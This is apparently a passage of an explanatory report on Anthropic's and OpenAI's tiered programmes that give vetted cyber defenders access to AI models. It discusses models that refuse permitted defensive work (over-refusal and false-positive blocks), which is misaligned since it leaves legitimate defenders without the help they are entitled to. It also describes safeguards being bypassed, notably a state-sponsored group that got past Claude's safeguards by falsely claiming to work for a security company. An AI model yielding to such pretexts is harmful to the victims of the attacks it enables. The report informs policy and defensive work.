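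By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems, so security firms need a second approval to use the programme for clients. With that approval, a firm's staff can use Claude on a client's behalf, as long as the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing products that customers operate themselves, but by December it accepted applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model.

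### How much the tiers unlock

OpenAI tested how often its models complete sensitive security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for the general public and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% for Red users. Blue access switched off the safeguards around the model, but the model's refusal training still blocked nearly all of these requests.

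Anthropic found a similar gap between its defensive and offensive tiers. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage simulated attacks and let it try each one five times. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards.

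These results are good evidence that the defensive tiers don't simply hand out offensive tools. They don't measure how often those tiers block someone who is analysing malware or reconstructing a break-in, because both tests used only tasks that the companies meant to block. Some jobs also span two tiers. Anthropic's Defense tier covers checking whether a vulnerability is real, but the surest check is often to write an exploit, which falls under the Red Team tier.

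### What users say

In July 2026, TechCrunch interviewed vulnerability researchers, who described inconsistent blocking and a turn to Chinese open-weight models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* says the complaint covers both the guardrails and the vetted programmes, and that they hinder network defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

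The companies expanded their programmes after the July interviews, but the complaints continued. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report from November in which some researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is consistent with OpenAI's rules, under which Blue alone doesn't loosen the safeguards on the newest models.

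Other users are enthusiastic. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, says GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day to finish research tasks that earlier models had failed at for weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Mark Lambert of the security firm ArmorCode told SecurityBrief US that verified access to Claude lets his teams reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary would.

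All of this is testimony from people whose experiences were especially bad or especially good. Vulnerability researchers do the work that most resembles an attack, so they probably get far more refusals than the average defender. The satisfied companies had already been admitted, and OpenAI chose to publicise Atkinson's comment. Neither group includes IT workers at small hospitals who never heard of the programmes, applicants whom a company turned down, or analysts whose requests have always gone through. The interviews show that some skilled people do have this problem, but not how common it is.

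Approved users can also run into refusals. Anthropic warns members to expect some blocks on permitted work while it refines its safeguards. An approval email from September 2026 directs members to a form for reporting false positives (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI tells approved users to contact its support team if a clearly defensive request is blocked. Both arrangements help the companies correct errors later, but an incident responder may not be able to wait.

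A survey of members would be better evidence than interviews. The security company Secure.com has published what it calls the first public map of how the industry uses Anthropic's programme, announced in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*. Secure.com is a member of the programme, and a study of how members use their access would also leave out people who were refused it.

### What defenders have found with the models

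Glasswing has the largest published results. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. So far, about a quarter of the total are rated critical or high severity.

These figures come from a survey of some of the partners, which produced 33 reports. The organisations sorted their findings differently, so their combined total is only approximate. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That would be about right if the partners who didn't report had done as well as those who did, since 33 is roughly a sixth of Glasswing's 200 members. But partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer.

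Even with an exact count, measuring what verified access added would require knowing how many of these flaws the same teams would have found with a public model or their existing scanners. The count also doesn't show how many flaws were repaired. When Anthropic (2026) announced further help for defenders on 8 October, it acknowledged that Glasswing hadn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

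OpenAI's most impressive results come from its own staff. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, and that the search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, cost $1.2 million. CyberScoop described the Linux results as exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, but TechCrunch described them as patches for 948 potential issues. Either would be cheap at about $1,270 each, but a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, while a potential issue may turn out to be nothing. The results show what the model can do for a team with no access limits and a large budget, which is not the position of most Daybreak members.

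### Who gets left out

Anthropic's Red Team tier excludes individuals, however good their record. A small testing firm that lacks a recognised accreditation or an equivalent, such as credit for a published vulnerability, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to identify a real business, but a mediocre company can meet them.

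Access also varies by country. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the Financial Times' list of 15 countries with new Glasswing partners. Most are in Europe and the English-speaking world, and the list also includes India, Japan and South Korea. None are in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, although the operators of the Hephaestus attack toolkit broke into organisations mainly in Southeast Asia.

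The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives some of the company's reasons for turning organisations away. Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use, and the risk that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria make finer distinctions than the June export-control order, which sorted users by nationality. Anthropic could still exclude a hospital because its country has intrusive security laws, which the hospital cannot control.

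Anthropic says Defense Access is open to regional hospitals, municipal utilities and small security firms, according to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*. Open-source maintainers and bug-bounty hunters can apply as individuals. Defense Access includes Anthropic's strongest cyber models, while OpenAI's Blue tier does not include OpenAI's strongest. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for open-source security.

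Anthropic gave American state and local governments $15 million in credits, but the credits covered only publicly available models, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

Many small organisations will never apply to either programme, but security vendors may reach more of them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how approved partners can build its cyber models into their products and services. Axios names IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. A town council that already pays one of these firms could benefit without proving anything to OpenAI. Volunteers and organisations that can't afford a vendor wouldn't benefit.

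Applying early is important for everyone. Two days is quick for vetting, but the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's threat report took control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

### Stolen accounts and false credentials

An account with fewer safeguards is more useful to a thief. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, a stolen Defense account would have raised the success rate from 0% to 8%, and a stolen Red Team account would have raised it to 68%. This is a good argument for having tiers, because most members don't need the access that would be most dangerous if stolen.

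The companies have tightened account security in response. OpenAI announced that it would require hardware security keys, small devices that users need in hand to log in, for all individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September. Anthropic limits API keys in its Defense tier to seven days and will stop allowing them there on 15 December. The Red Team tier already requires members to turn API keys off. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, whereas one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks.

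These measures don't stop a dishonest member, or an attacker patient enough to build a genuine-looking firm. The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign merely told Claude that it worked for a security company. An intelligence service could set up a real one, and some of its staff would easily earn professional certificates. Verification makes such deception slower and more expensive, and gives the provider names, documents and a record of what the account did.

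For this reason, Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep their data. This is awkward for defenders because their prompts may contain stolen passwords or a client's confidential code. Members that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can avoid this requirement, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Hugging Face valued its self-hosted model partly because its data stayed on its own systems.

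### The companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Success in cybersecurity used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. A penetration-testing firm that fails Anthropic's review may have to compete with one that passed.

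Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but to the same company. Both companies also sell their own security tools, so some of the firms they vet are or could become competitors. The evidence reviewed here doesn't show that either has used its programme to hold back a rival, though outsiders would find it hard to tell.

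Somebody has to decide who gets access, and a company that will be blamed for misuse has good reason to want control. But an outside body could make the decision more independent. Anthropic already accepts accreditations from bodies such as CREST, which certifies penetration testers, as part of the evidence it considers. If one such body vetted defenders for every provider, defenders would have to prove themselves only once, and a company would need a public reason to exclude someone with a valid certificate. However, a single list of trusted accounts would be a more attractive target for forgers.

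### Doing without permission

A defender can avoid vetting by running an open-weight model. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, draws this lesson from the Hugging Face break-in.

Open-weight models are now quite a good substitute for some offensive work. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on 25 November 2026, tests models on 100 private exercises in breaking into web applications. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. Refusals may have lowered some of the closed models' scores, and Opus 5 is not Anthropic's strongest model for security. But these caveats matter less to a freelance tester who can't join a Red tier and has to use what is available without permission. On this test, DeepSeek did about as well as any model listed.

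Most organisations would be wise to have both verified access and the local fallback that Cisco Talos recommends. They can use verified access to look for flaws in advance, when the strongest model is most valuable and a refusal does little harm, and keep the fallback for emergencies. The fallback also protects them if a provider withdraws its best models at short notice, as Anthropic had to in June.

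Talos's proposal that companies in one industry share a model could help small organisations that lack the staff to run their own. The group would still have to decide whom to admit and watch for stolen accounts, and no AI company would be monitoring the traffic. But a group such as a hospital association would have some advantages in controlling access, because it already knows which hospitals exist and has no security product to sell them.

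Providers can also run the model themselves and hand over only the results. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, offers open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models. The volunteer maintainers don't need general access to a dangerous model, and the provider mainly has to check that they maintain the project.
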